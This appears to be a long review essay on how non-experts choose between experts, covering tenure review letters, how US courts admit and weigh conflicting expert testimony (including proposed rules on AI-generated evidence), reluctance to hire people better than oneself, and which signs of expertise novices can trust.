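A newer study, *External review letters in academic promotion and tenure decisions* by Madera, Spitzmueller and colleagues, analysed 995 letters about 195 candidates at one research university. It compared the letters with the share of votes each candidate received, and concluded that letters reflect the characteristics of the people who write them. The votes are a poor test of the letters' validity because the committee members had read the letters. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the members had believed them. A proper test would compare the letters with the candidates' work over the following decade, and how well letters predict that work is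 still largely unknown.

Such a test would be hard to run. Candidates who are refused tenure usually have to leave, and they may then have less time or money for research, so their later work isn't a fair comparison. Range restriction would also be a problem. A contributor to *Spotlight on Promotion Letters*, a collection of short comments on the subject, writes that universities, especially those seeking a higher research profile, increasingly weed out candidates in the years before the tenure decision.

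Tenure letters also involve a kind of luck that the Italian system mostly avoids. An Italian evaluator judges hundreds of candidates in the same field, so a harsh one treats them all alike. The writer of a tenure letter usually assesses one candidate, so a harsh writer puts only that candidate at a disadvantage. In UC Merced's *New Study Suggests Chance Plays a Bigger Role Than One Might Think*, Spitzmueller argues that because candidates seldom control who writes about them, the system doesn't always promote the best researchers. On UC Merced's website, her team recommends that universities first check in their own data whether the letter writers' characteristics predict promotion better than the candidates' productivity does. If so, some universities might drop the letters, and others might ask every writer the same specific questions, as in a structured interview. Research on interviews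 makes this a sensible idea, but that research didn't test letters.

Tenure committees respond to something besides publication counts. *Review of External Promotion & Tenure Review Letters* cites a large study of assistant professors in sociology, computer science and English, in which differences in productivity explained only part of the gap between men's and women's chances of tenure. Bias could explain the rest, or aspects of the work that publication counts miss, and nobody can tell which from the decisions alone.

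If the Italian results carry over, a university would get slightly better advice by asking more accomplished researchers for letters. It would probably gain less than an Italian committee does from a strong member, because letter writers work alone, without an admired colleague present to make them more careful.

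## How do courts choose between experts they cannot follow?

A university that can't judge a chemist's work asks other chemists to write letters about it. An American court with the same problem usually hears two chemists who contradict each other, each paid by one side and chosen by its lawyers to help it win. The judge decides which experts the jury may hear, and the jury (or the judge, in a trial without one) decides whom to believe. The gap in expertise between jurors and experts is often as wide as in Plato's example of the doctor, and each side has had months to make its expert look good.

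### Experts hired to win

Lawyers surveyed by Mossman and Kapp (1998) said that knowledge of the particular topic and the ability to explain it clearly were among the qualities that mattered most in a mental health expert. Few lawyers would say in a survey that they want an expert who will agree with them. But an expert whose opinion damages the case is no use to the lawyer, however clearly she explains it, and a lawyer with enough money can consult several experts and call only the most helpful.

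Letting each side choose its own expert produces disagreement even if every expert is honest. Suppose experts' estimates of an injured worker's lost earnings follow a bell curve around the right figure, with a standard deviation of $100,000. Each lawyer consults five experts and hires the one with the most favourable estimate. On average, that estimate will be 1.16 standard deviations, or $116,000, better for the client than the right figure, so the two experts in court will be about $230,000 apart on average.

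On yes-or-no questions, the jury can't see how the field divides. If 95% of toxicologists think a chemical is harmless, a lawyer who phones them at random has an even chance of finding a dissenter within 14 calls. The jury then sees one toxicologist on each side, so it can't use agreement among experts, the sign Goldman recommended to novices.

Experts also tend to favour the side that hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on standard measures of risk. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. Lawyers hadn't picked these experts for their opinions, so selection can't explain the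 difference.

### The judge as gatekeeper

Under an older test, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), judges asked whether a method was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide for themselves whether expert evidence is reliable, and suggested several factors to consider. In 1999, it extended this duty to technical experts who aren't scientists. Many states have adopted a similar approach, while others have kept the *Frye* test.

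Jurs (2015), in *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, asked trial judges in six states which *Daubert* factors helped them. Of the 996 judges he contacted, 158 gave complete answers.

| *Daubert* factor | Judges who find it helpful |
|---|---|
| The field generally accepts the technique | 96% |
| The technique is testable, and someone has tested it | 91% |
| Other scientists have reviewed it, or a journal has published it | 88% |
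| Standards control how people use it | 81% |
| It has a known or potential error rate | 70% |

The most popular factor requires the least science, since a judge only has to find out what people in the field think. But a whole field can be wrong. Bitemark examiners presumably accept bitemark analysis, yet presidential science advisers reported in 2016 that they had found no empirical evidence that it works (Skene 2018, *Up to the Courts*).

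Under the main test, now in Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's testimony must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that all this is more likely than not. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions about how much weight the evidence deserved. A judge who doubted an expert's method could then admit the testimony and leave the doubt to the jury. Under the amendment, judges must resolve such doubts themselves, so their own understanding of science matters more.

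### Do judges understand the tests they apply?

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that some possible observation must be able to prove a scientific claim wrong. Only 4% clearly understood error rates.

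An error rate is easy to misread. Suppose a method for matching bullets to guns gives a false match for 1% of guns that didn't fire the bullet. If the police test 200 such guns, they should expect two false matches. A judge who takes "1% error rate" to mean that a given match has a 99% chance of being right could be badly mistaken, depending on how the police found the gun.

The survey is 25 years old, and explaining a concept to an interviewer is harder than using it. A judge who can't define falsifiability might still notice that nobody has checked whether a method works. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (Meixner and Seidman Diamond, 2014) gives some support to this more generous view. Meixner and Seidman Diamond counted how many words judges wrote about each consideration in 208 federal cases. Judges often analysed the quality of the expert's method in detail without mentioning a numerical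 error rate, and they wrote more about this than about any other *Daubert* factor. Their analysis of the method also predicted whether they admitted the evidence.

So judges consider more than whether a journal published the work. But a judge's long analysis can be wrong, and a judge who has already decided to exclude an expert will naturally write at length about the expert's mistakes.

*The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested whether judges notice bad science. Florida judges read about a psychologist's study offered as evidence in a sexual harassment case. Some read about a sound study. In other versions, the study lacked a control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or used an experimenter who knew which group each participant was in.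 Neither the flaws nor peer review reliably changed whether judges would admit the study. Few judges would have admitted any version, which left little room for a difference to appear, and sceptical judges may have had other reasons for keeping it out. Still, of the research on judges, this experiment is the closest to Kruger and Dunning's marking experiment, and the judges did worse than the participants there who were weak at grammar.

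Judges do better at comparing whole fields. For *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), Garrett, Gardner and colleagues surveyed 164 judges from 39 states. The judges rated DNA as the most reliable forensic evidence and bitemarks and shoeprints as the least. That roughly matches the research, since Skene counts thousands of studies on simple DNA samples and none that support bitemarks. According to a 2025 summary by CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, the judges seemed to underestimate the error rates of most methods, but much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did.

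Like Kruger and Dunning's weak markers, these judges seem better at ranking competence than at estimating its level. Misjudging the level is more serious in a courtroom than on a hiring committee, because a judge deciding whether to admit an expert has to compare the expert with a fixed standard.

### Evidence from a machine

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI system, but it doesn't clearly cover a witness who knows nothing about the system and only reports its output. For example, a police officer might run a facial recognition program and read out the name it produced. In 2025, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707, which would have held such output to the same reliability standards as a human expert's testimony. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it.

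Furman, who chairs the committee, sets out a revised draft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown it to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing that it seldom makes mistakes.

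Lawyers can't cross-examine a program, so the committee's draft also suggests that, once the evidence is admitted, judges warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Since AI can't be cross-examined, Bellin would extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI.

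None of this is likely to become law soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put Rule 707 more than three years away at the earliest. The committee met again on 15 October 2026, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### What jurors go by

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether exposure to industrial chemicals had made a worker ill. They varied the credentials of the worker's expert and how technical his language was. When the expert spoke plainly, his credentials made little difference. When his testimony was hard to follow, jurors found him more persuasive if his credentials were strong.

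Jurors seem to judge an expert's argument if they can follow it and otherwise judge the expert, which is roughly what Goldman advises. But this gives lawyers a bad incentive, because a side with a distinguished expert and a weak argument may do better if nobody understands the argument.

Plain language doesn't guarantee that jurors will see a flaw. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested people eligible for jury service on faults much like those in the experiment with judges. The participants gave some sign of noticing a missing control group, but not a confound or experimenter bias. It makes sense that a missing control group is the easiest to see, because anyone can ask "compared with what?" Finding a confound means thinking of another explanation for the result, which often takes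 knowledge of the subject.

Skene adds that jurors without information about error tend to give an expert's conclusions too much weight. They rely on what they already believed about fingerprints or ballistics and on how confident the expert seems. The problem is especially bad in fields where the expert's method is her own judgement, because neither judge nor juror can observe the reasoning she used to compare two bullets.

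### Brewer's argument

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that, because of problems like these, non-expert judges and jurors often can't make a justified choice between conflicting scientific experts.

Brewer considers four ways a juror could choose between experts. She lacks the knowledge to assess the science herself. Looking for contradictions and bad reasoning won't separate two competent experts, because both will have coherent stories. She could watch how they behave on the stand, but a calm manner is little evidence that an expert is right about toxicology. Comparing credentials doesn't help in the many trials where both experts have good ones. If their credentials differ, she needs to know which ones matter in toxicology, and for that she would need another expert, whom she would also have to choose.

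If all four fail, her choice is arbitrary as far as the science goes, even if it happens to be right. Brewer thinks this wrongs the losing party, because a legal system owes people decisions based on reasons, a requirement he calls intellectual due process. He proposes that whoever decides the case should understand both the law and the relevant science.

In a civil case, the burden of proof lets a court decide without choosing between the experts, but only when the jury finds them equally believable. The plaintiff normally has to show that her claim is more likely than not, so she loses a tie. Brewer's juror, however, usually believes one of the experts, perhaps because he was better at explaining things.

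Another reply is that even a weak ability to judge experts is clearly better than a lottery over many trials. A juror who judges experts as well as Kruger and Dunning's weak markers judged grammar would pick the better of two 62% of the time. But that success rate is a poor explanation to give a defendant who lost his only trial. The figure is also too high for a courtroom, because the lawyers have already screened out the experts who look bad. This severe range restriction leaves two polished witnesses whose visible differences may reveal little about who is right.

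Brewer's argument is weakest where someone has tested the experts on cases with known answers. A juror who can't compare two bullets can understand that examiners wrongly declared a match in one comparison out of fifty. According to Skene, the main purpose of empirical studies in court is to put the limits of an expert's method into terms that lay people can use. The juror still has to decide whether to trust that the test was fair, and lawyers will hire experts to dispute that too, but this is a narrower question than which bullet came from which gun.

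Brewer's argument is therefore convincing for disputes such as whether a chemical caused one worker's illness, where nobody can test either expert on the question, but much less convincing for fingerprints.

His remedy would be hard to carry out, because a judge with a chemistry degree is still a novice in epidemiology, and no court could keep a judge for every science. Li's results at NIH suggest that a scientist from a neighbouring field may be nearly as good, so the judge might not need training in the exact field. But she would still have to be a working scientist, which is a lot to ask of a judge.

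### Four remedies

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court recommended countering weak but admissible evidence with "vigorous cross-examination", opposing evidence and careful instructions to the jury. Cross-examination can expose an expert who contradicts himself or has never published on the subject. It works less well on an honest expert who is wrong, and the lawyer asking the questions is usually a novice too.

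Hearing from an opposing expert may not help jurors judge expert evidence. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence*, gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. In some versions, a prosecution expert explained the problems with his methods. This made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling sound research from flawed. An opposing expert could therefore reduce jurors' trust in a careful scientist as much as in a careless one.

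Judges can also appoint their own expert, whom neither side has picked, but they rarely do. Of the 118 judges in Jurs' survey who had ruled on a challenge to an expert's reliability, only nine had ever used an independent expert to decide one, while 101 had held a hearing with testimony. Cecil and Willging's survey for the Federal Judicial Center, *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), found that when judges do appoint an expert, the result nearly always follows that expert's advice. The choice of expert then largely decides the case. That's an improvement if the judge picks well, but the jury may never learn that another good expert would have disagreed.

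The lost-earnings example compares a single neutral expert with the two experts the lawyers chose after each lawyer had consulted five.

| What the court does | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Adopts one side's figure | $134,000 |
| Adopts a single neutral expert's figure | $100,000 |
| Splits the difference between the two sides | $47,000 |

(The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error.) Splitting the difference works so well because the lawyers' biases cancel out and their searches drew on ten experts instead of one. It would do worse if one side could afford a longer search, and it doesn't help when the court must decide whether the chemical caused the illness at all. Still, the result suggests that a neutral expert is most valuable when the court would otherwise have to side completely with one party's witness.

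Some courts, especially in Australia, instead have the experts testify together. The experts meet before the trial and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. Then they sit side by side, answer the judge's questions and can question each other. An expert may find it harder to exaggerate in front of a colleague who will notice, much as Italian evaluators wrote longer reports when a top researcher sat on their committee. The judge also has fewer disputes to settle. American judges know parts of this method. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) lists 17 ways to manage experts, including asking them to specify where they agree and hearing the two sides' experts issue by issue. Judges who have used joint testimony tend to like it, but that doesn't show they reach the right answer more often.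 A forceful expert could also dominate a hesitant one who knows more.

Training judges is the most direct way to narrow the expertise gap. In Garrett and colleagues' survey, judges with more training in forensic science reported excluding a higher percentage of the evidence. The training wasn't randomly assigned, so sceptical judges may have signed up for more of it. As with the Italian committees, being stricter also doesn't necessarily mean judging better. Only about 30% of the judges had received more than a week of such training. The judges most wanted more of it on digital, DNA and toxicology evidence, which they already considered more reliable than other kinds.

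### Courts seldom learn who was right

The evidence for each of these remedies lacks a measure of whether the court believed the right expert. An employer sees how its hire performs and a grant panel can count citations, but a court that believes the wrong toxicologist usually never finds out. An appeal court mostly reviews whether the judge followed the law, and by then the jury has been discharged.

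Experts can lack this feedback as well. Skene compares a forensic examiner with a mechanic, who finds out at once that she was wrong about the fuel pump when the car still won't start. Many examiners get little or no such correction. In 2008, a firearms examiner told federal judge Jed Rakoff that his error rate was zero, because every defendant in cases where he had testified had been convicted. But the juries had presumably relied on his testimony, so the convictions were not an independent check on it. A study that checks tenure letters against the votes of the committees that read them has the same flaw.

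For *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), Garrett and Neufeld read the trial transcripts of 137 people who were convicted after forensic analysts testified for the prosecution, and who were later exonerated by DNA testing. In 82 of the trials, or 60%, an analyst had drawn conclusions that the science didn't support. Judges admitted this testimony, and cross-examination didn't prevent the convictions. The 60% doesn't measure how often courts believe a bad expert, because the study looked only at wrongful convictions.

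Researchers could learn more by staging trials about questions with known answers. They could fire a bullet themselves, then present mock jurors with two real experts who disagree about whether it came from a particular gun. Comparing how often jurors believe the right expert with cross-examination, a neutral expert or joint testimony would directly measure each procedure's validity, at least for disputes with checkable answers.

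## Do people avoid choosing candidates better than themselves?

A professor who helps to choose a new colleague might have something to lose by picking the best candidate, unlike a juror deciding which of two toxicologists to believe. The new colleague could make her look mediocre or even replace her. Better judgement doesn't help if the choosers can already tell who the best candidate is but don't want to work with her.

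### Why professors have tenure

The economist Lorne Carmichael thinks this conflict explains why universities give professors permanent jobs. In *Incentives in Academics*, Carmichael (1988) models a department as an internal labour market. The university wants the best recruits but depends on its existing professors to pick them. In the magazine Policy Options, he contrasts universities with sports teams, whose managers know the game and can spot young talent themselves. A dean trained in mathematics can't tell which of two young historians is better, so the history professors have to choose.

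After some years, though, even the dean can see which historians have been productive. If he used this knowledge to dismiss the weakest, professors would have a good reason not to hire anyone better than themselves, because doing so would make their own dismissal more likely. Carmichael concludes that professors will only hire the best candidates if they have tenure. In effect, the university gives up the power to dismiss weak professors in order to get honest advice about candidates.

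Cater, Lew and Pivato list the assumptions behind Carmichael's 1988 model in *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*. The model assumes that research output depends on ability, not effort, and that a professor's expected output stays the same throughout her career. It also assumes that professors dislike risk and can't return to academic work once they leave. Cater, Lew and Pivato object that output declines with age, so the model underestimates the cost of tenure. But declining output also gives older professors more to fear from young ones, as Carmichael says in *Policy Options*.

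In a later model from Panova's (2014) *Contracts, Job Security and Development of the University*, a senior professor has reason to avoid better candidates only if he is less talented than the average candidate. He can see every candidate's talent and hires one of them. The administrator can't tell candidates apart, but later learns how good the two professors are and may replace one with a random candidate. If talent is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random candidate averages 0.5. A senior professor with a talent of 0.7 can safely hire the best person available, because replacing him with a random candidate would probably make the department worse. A professor at 0.4 who hires a 0.9 will lose his job, but if he hires a 0.3, the administrator will replace the newcomer instead. He will therefore hire the weaker candidate if he values his job more than having a brilliant colleague. Tenure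 removes this incentive, as does a long, fixed term as head of department.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered* (2010) points out that administrators could also avoid the problem by consulting experts at other institutions, who have no job at stake. Universities already do this when they request tenure letters. Masten (2024), in *Faculty Privilege*, objects that managers everywhere may be reluctant to hire strong people, yet companies rarely offer jobs for life.

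Masten also has evidence on whether professors should do the hiring. In 1970, they had at least joint control over personnel decisions at between a quarter and just over a third of American institutions, depending on the decision. Masten estimates that this control raised research output at the institutions that had it, and would have lowered output at the others. By 2001, professors had a binding say over appointments and tenure at just under 70% of institutions, and the effect had disappeared. The 1970 estimate suggests that professors can choose well where research matters, but it doesn't show that they would choose badly without tenure.

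Universities seem to find tenure less essential than Carmichael does. According to Cater and colleagues, the share of US faculty who had tenure or were on track for it fell from 57% in 1975 to 31% in 2007. However, many of the remaining faculty may have no part in hiring.

Florida provided something closer to a test in 2022, when it weakened tenure at its public universities by introducing regular reviews of tenured professors. If Carmichael is right, professors there should have started hiring weaker colleagues. TaxProf Blog's *The Impact Of Post-Tenure Review On Faculty Productivity And Retention* (2025) summarises a study by Simon Quach and Zhengyi Yu, who compared Florida with nearby states and found that the research records of new hires got worse. But they think this was because the best applicants went elsewhere, which would have happened even if the professors choosing them were unselfish.

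The state university system disputes the whole study. In *No “Brain Drain” from the SUS’s Post-Tenure Review*, Jewell (2025) notes that the study covers only one year of reviews, and suggests that house prices and political changes to the curriculum could explain why researchers left. Both could also have put off applicants, so the Florida figures are very weak evidence about professors' motives.

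### Managers who fear their subordinates

Friebel and Raith (2004) argue in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* that firms discourage employees from going over their manager's head partly so that managers feel safe hiring good people.

An earlier draft, Friebel and Raith (2001), explains the model in detail. An owner employs a manager, who recruits a worker. Each employee is either good or bad at the job, and a good worker would also make a good manager. The manager chooses how likely the worker is to be good, from 0 to 100%. Finding a good worker takes effort, and so does getting the owner to approve a bad one. Wages are fixed, and a manager who loses his job has to take a lower-paid one. The owner sees only whether the team's project succeeds, but a good worker may be able to tell her that the manager is bad. If that happens, the owner promotes the worker and dismisses the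 manager. Otherwise, she keeps the manager if the project succeeded and replaces him if it failed.

Suppose a bad manager's project succeeds with probability *g* if he has a good worker and *b* if he has a bad one, and the worker's message reaches the owner with probability *m*. With a good worker he keeps his job only if the project succeeds and the message doesn't get through, which has probability *g*(1 − *m*). With a bad worker, he keeps it with probability *b*. The bad worker is therefore safer for him when

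**m > 1 − b/g**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the project succeeds 40% of the time with a good worker and 20% with a bad one. If a quarter of messages get through, a bad manager has a 30% chance of keeping his job with a good worker, so he wants one. If three quarters get through, that chance drops to 10%, and he will deliberately recruit a bad worker. A good manager doesn't have this problem in the model, because no worker is better than he is.

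The owner therefore faces a trade-off, because listening to workers exposes bad managers but also encourages them to hire workers who have nothing to report. Friebel and Raith show that blocking all messages can be better than allowing them all, and always is if the owner has no other check on the manager's hiring, gets no other benefit from open communication, and cares no more about the future than about the present. Severance pay can also reduce the manager's fear. Tenure works less well, since the owner would be stuck with a manager whose project had failed. But a university can't stop its dean from reading what junior professors publish, so Friebel and Raith accept that tenure may be its only option.

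A manager is most tempted to avoid hiring someone better than himself when results reveal little about him. If the owner would keep him even after a failure, hiring a good worker can only endanger his job. This is a problem in fields where outsiders can't judge the work, because the people choosing candidates are hard to replace with outsiders and hard to hold responsible for a bad choice.

Friebel and Raith's evidence that real managers behave this way comes mostly from the management literature. They quote two management writers, South and Matejka, who wrote in 1990 that weak managers avoid hiring people who would show them up. They also cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% let employees appraise their superiors. The survey result fits the theory, but firms might instead avoid such appraisals to protect employees from vindictive bosses.

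### Jealousy without a threat

People whose jobs are safe may still not want to be outdone. In *Tainted recommendations*, Garcia, Song and Tesser (2010) proposed that people protect their standing on whatever they are best at. For example, a professor proud of her long publication list might recommend against a candidate whose list could overtake hers. Garcia and colleagues found this bias in both imaginary and real decisions.

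The Psychologist describes an experiment in which participants imagined having a job that was attractive for either its pay or its role in decision-making. When asked what to offer a new recruit, they tended to suggest the advantage they didn't have themselves. They also said their own advantage would matter most to their self-esteem.

If this happens in real appointments, tenure won't prevent it, because the professor is protecting her pride, not her salary. But she won't necessarily choose a worse colleague. She might prefer someone with fewer but better papers, who could be what the department needs. The bias does harm when the job needs more of the quality in which she doesn't want to be surpassed, such as surgical skill in a surgical department. We can't estimate from the experiment how many good candidates lose jobs this way, because choosing what to offer an imaginary recruit matters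 much less than choosing a colleague for twenty years.

People may avoid choosing candidates better than themselves without realizing it. Seljeseth (2019), in a doctoral thesis, considers whether leaders who feel threatened come to see their followers as less competent. If they do, a head of department who felt threatened by a strong candidate could reject him and sincerely believe he was mediocre.

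### Is it fear or poor judgement?

Better employees seem to hire better ones. *Recruiting Talent* (Board, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Sadzik, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Gupta in which more productive sales managers hired more productive salespeople. Those salespeople stayed highly productive after moving to another team, so their first managers hadn't just been good at coaching them.

But we would see this pattern whether weak managers failed to recognise talent or recognised it and kept it out. A better test would compare choosers who will work beside the person they pick with choosers who won't. The evaluators on the Italian promotion committees are roughly the second kind, since they were already full professors and most of the candidates weren't their colleagues. More accomplished evaluators still chose slightly better, which suggests that evaluators' ability matters even when they have little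 fear of being outshone. We don't know how much that fear adds in an ordinary workplace.

### When the people chosen do the choosing

A weak appointment can do further damage once the person appointed starts appointing others. In a model of this process by Board and colleagues, recruiters don't feel threatened by any candidate, but talented recruiters are better at spotting talent. Board and colleagues support this assumption partly with the Dunning–Kruger effect.

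Workers in the model are either talented or untalented. Talented applicants pass every firm's test, and untalented ones fail with probability *p*, which measures the firm's skill at screening. If a fraction *q* of applicants are talented, the fraction of recruits who are talented is

**q / (1 − (1 − q)p)**

In one of their examples, a quarter of all applicants are talented, and *p* is 0.4 plus half the fraction of the firm's staff who are talented. A firm that starts with 25% talented staff has a *p* of about 0.53, so 41% of its first recruits are talented. As these recruits replace retiring staff, the firm gets better at screening. But if it always has first choice of the applicants, its share of talented staff levels off at about 48%, because some untalented applicants still get through. If the firm started with only talented staff, their share would fall to the same 48%.

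If all firms hired from the same pool, the differences between them would therefore disappear. Board and colleagues show that these differences last in a competitive market because, when talent is scarce, firms with talented staff benefit most from good applicants. Those firms pay more and get first choice, which leaves the others with a poorer pool. This may help explain Waldinger's finding, which they also cite, that German universities that lost star professors under the Nazis made permanently worse appointments. If the universities had lost only good judges, they should eventually have recovered, but they may also have lost the applicants those professors attracted.

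An invented example shows how quickly a line of choosers can recover if the pool stays the same. Each chooser picks the top-rated of ten candidates, who then becomes the next chooser. Ability in the pool follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The validity of a chooser's ratings is 0.3 plus 0.1 times her own ability. Since the best-rated of ten candidates has an average rating of 1.54,

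**next chooser's average ability = 1.54 × (0.3 + 0.1 × current chooser's ability)**

| | Weak first chooser | Strong first chooser |
|---|---|---|
| First chooser | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| First pick | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Second pick | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Third pick | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Both lines end up at about 0.55, and after two picks it hardly matters who chose first. The weak chooser has a validity of only 0.2, but the average candidate in her pool is far better than she is, so even a choice slightly better than random is a big improvement. The strong chooser judges much better but still can't find her equal among ten ordinary candidates. Her line declines from 2 to 0.55 without any jealousy, although Garcia and colleagues suggested that jealousy may help to explain why top departments lose their prestige.

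Lasting improvement has to come mostly from a better pool of applicants. With this pool, even a perfect judge's picks would have an average ability of only 1.54. If good choosers instead attract good applicants, so that the pool's average is always half the current chooser's ability, both lines move towards 1.33. If the pool improves by 0.2 with each pick for some other reason, as it might when AI systems help to choose later AI systems, the line eventually rises by a little over 0.2 per pick.

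Choosers who block anyone better than themselves have the opposite effect. If they can see exactly who is better, no pick will exceed the person who made it, and ability can only fall along the line. Weak choosers can't judge candidates that accurately. Suppose the chooser at −1 fears being outshone and hires the lowest-rated of the ten candidates. With a validity of 0.2, that person's ability averages −0.31, so she will usually hire someone better than herself by mistake. If everyone after her does the same, the line settles at about −0.40. The chooser at +2, with a validity of 0.5, would be much better at identifying weak candidates, and her first pick would average −0.77.

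## Which signs of expertise can a non-expert trust?

The last example assumed a validity of 0.2 for the weak chooser. A real non-expert's validity depends on which signs she uses, since she can't assess the work itself. Goldman lists five sources of evidence for judging experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He doesn't measure how often these sources lead a novice to the better expert, but other researchers have measured this for some of them.

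Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* considers experts who know more than their listeners and also want something from them, such as a sale, a vote or a grant. These experts may have a reason to mislead, unlike the stranger giving directions whom philosophers of testimony tend to imagine. A job candidate is in the same position. The chooser needs to know whether he is an expert at all, whether he is better than his rivals, whether he is being sincere, and whether what he is saying now is likely to be true. A sign that helps answer one of these questions may be useless for the others.

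### Arguments and interests

Goldman suggests that a novice can judge two experts by watching which one rebuts the other. This works best when the experts argue face to face, haven't rehearsed and gain nothing by winning. A coached expert can seem to rebut the other without doing so, and Guerrero points out that the audience won't notice an empty answer because it isn't following the content. Job candidates also rarely debate each other, so a hiring committee usually hears them one at a time.

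An expert's interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well, which would explain part of the gap. But a reader who knew nothing about cancer would still learn something from the source of the funding.

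Knowing experts' interests helps a non-expert most when one expert has a stake and the other doesn't. It helps very little when they all have one. If five surgeons apply for a job, the committee already knows that they all want it, and knowing this doesn't show whether any of them is a good surgeon. Goldman worries about biases that a whole field shares, for example when researchers exaggerate their evidence to compete for funding. A novice who consults more experts in that field will hear the same exaggeration again.

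Sometimes it's possible to change the expert's interests instead. Guerrero mentions the Chinese airline officials responsible for protecting their company's computers from the year-2000 bug, who were on a plane as 2000 began. Passengers could find that reassuring without understanding the software, because the officials' own safety depended on it too.

### Does it help to count experts?

If nine engineers say a bridge is safe and one says it isn't, most people would side with the nine. Goldman thinks the numbers can mislead, and uses probability theory to show why. Suppose two experts both say that a claim is true. Their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by

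**P(first says so, if true) / P(first says so, if false) × P(second agrees with first, if true) / P(second agrees with first, if false)**

When an expert who is right 80% of the time says a claim is true, the odds that it is true go up by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If a second, equally accurate expert agrees after working independently, the odds go up by another factor of 4, for a total of 16. But a disciple who repeats whatever the first expert says is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false, so the total stays at 4 no matter how many disciples agree. If a colleague checks the first expert's work, and would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it's false, the colleague's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5.

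Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general, and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. He also gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an example of how a dependent opinion might count as evidence. Suppose you are cheating in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad both give another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth, so his answer seems to add nothing to hers. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has replied that it may add something if Chad first considered whether Beth was good at logic, because his decision to copy her is then evidence about Beth. Similarly, a guru's following is slight evidence of expertise if the followers had good reasons for choosing that guru.

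Barnett thinks agreement adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty. He imagines that Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people use its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it's male, you should be undecided, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method.

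Coady also draws on the economics of information cascades, in which people choose one after another and can see earlier choices. Suppose two hospitals reject a surgeon, one after the other. A third forms a good impression of her but reasons that two bad impressions outweigh it, so it rejects her too, and every later hospital reasons the same way. Twenty rejections then contain about as much information as two. Counting how many experts agree therefore works when they reached their opinions separately, and a non-expert often can't tell whether they did.

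### Credentials, rank and reputation

Goldman treats a credential as a record of what other experts thought of the holder. If novices can verify a few experts by their results, they therefore have some reason to trust the people those experts trained or recommend.

Guerrero describes how credentials can become unreliable. Colleges have financial reasons to let weak students graduate, and professional bodies are reluctant to expel their members. Some industries have set up institutions and journals to support whatever they want people to believe. An outsider may not be able to tell a sham institution from a real one, so even judging a credential can take expertise.

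In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether specialists know who among them is best. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. The participants introduced themselves, then rated from 0 to 10 how well each person, including themselves, would answer factual questions about their subject. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed their answers and tried again.

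Participants largely agreed about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated between 0.68 and 0.94 with the average rating from their peers, even in workshops where most of them had just met and had heard each other speak for about a minute. They seem to have relied heavily on seniority, because the peer ratings correlated between 0.49 and 0.84 with years of experience.

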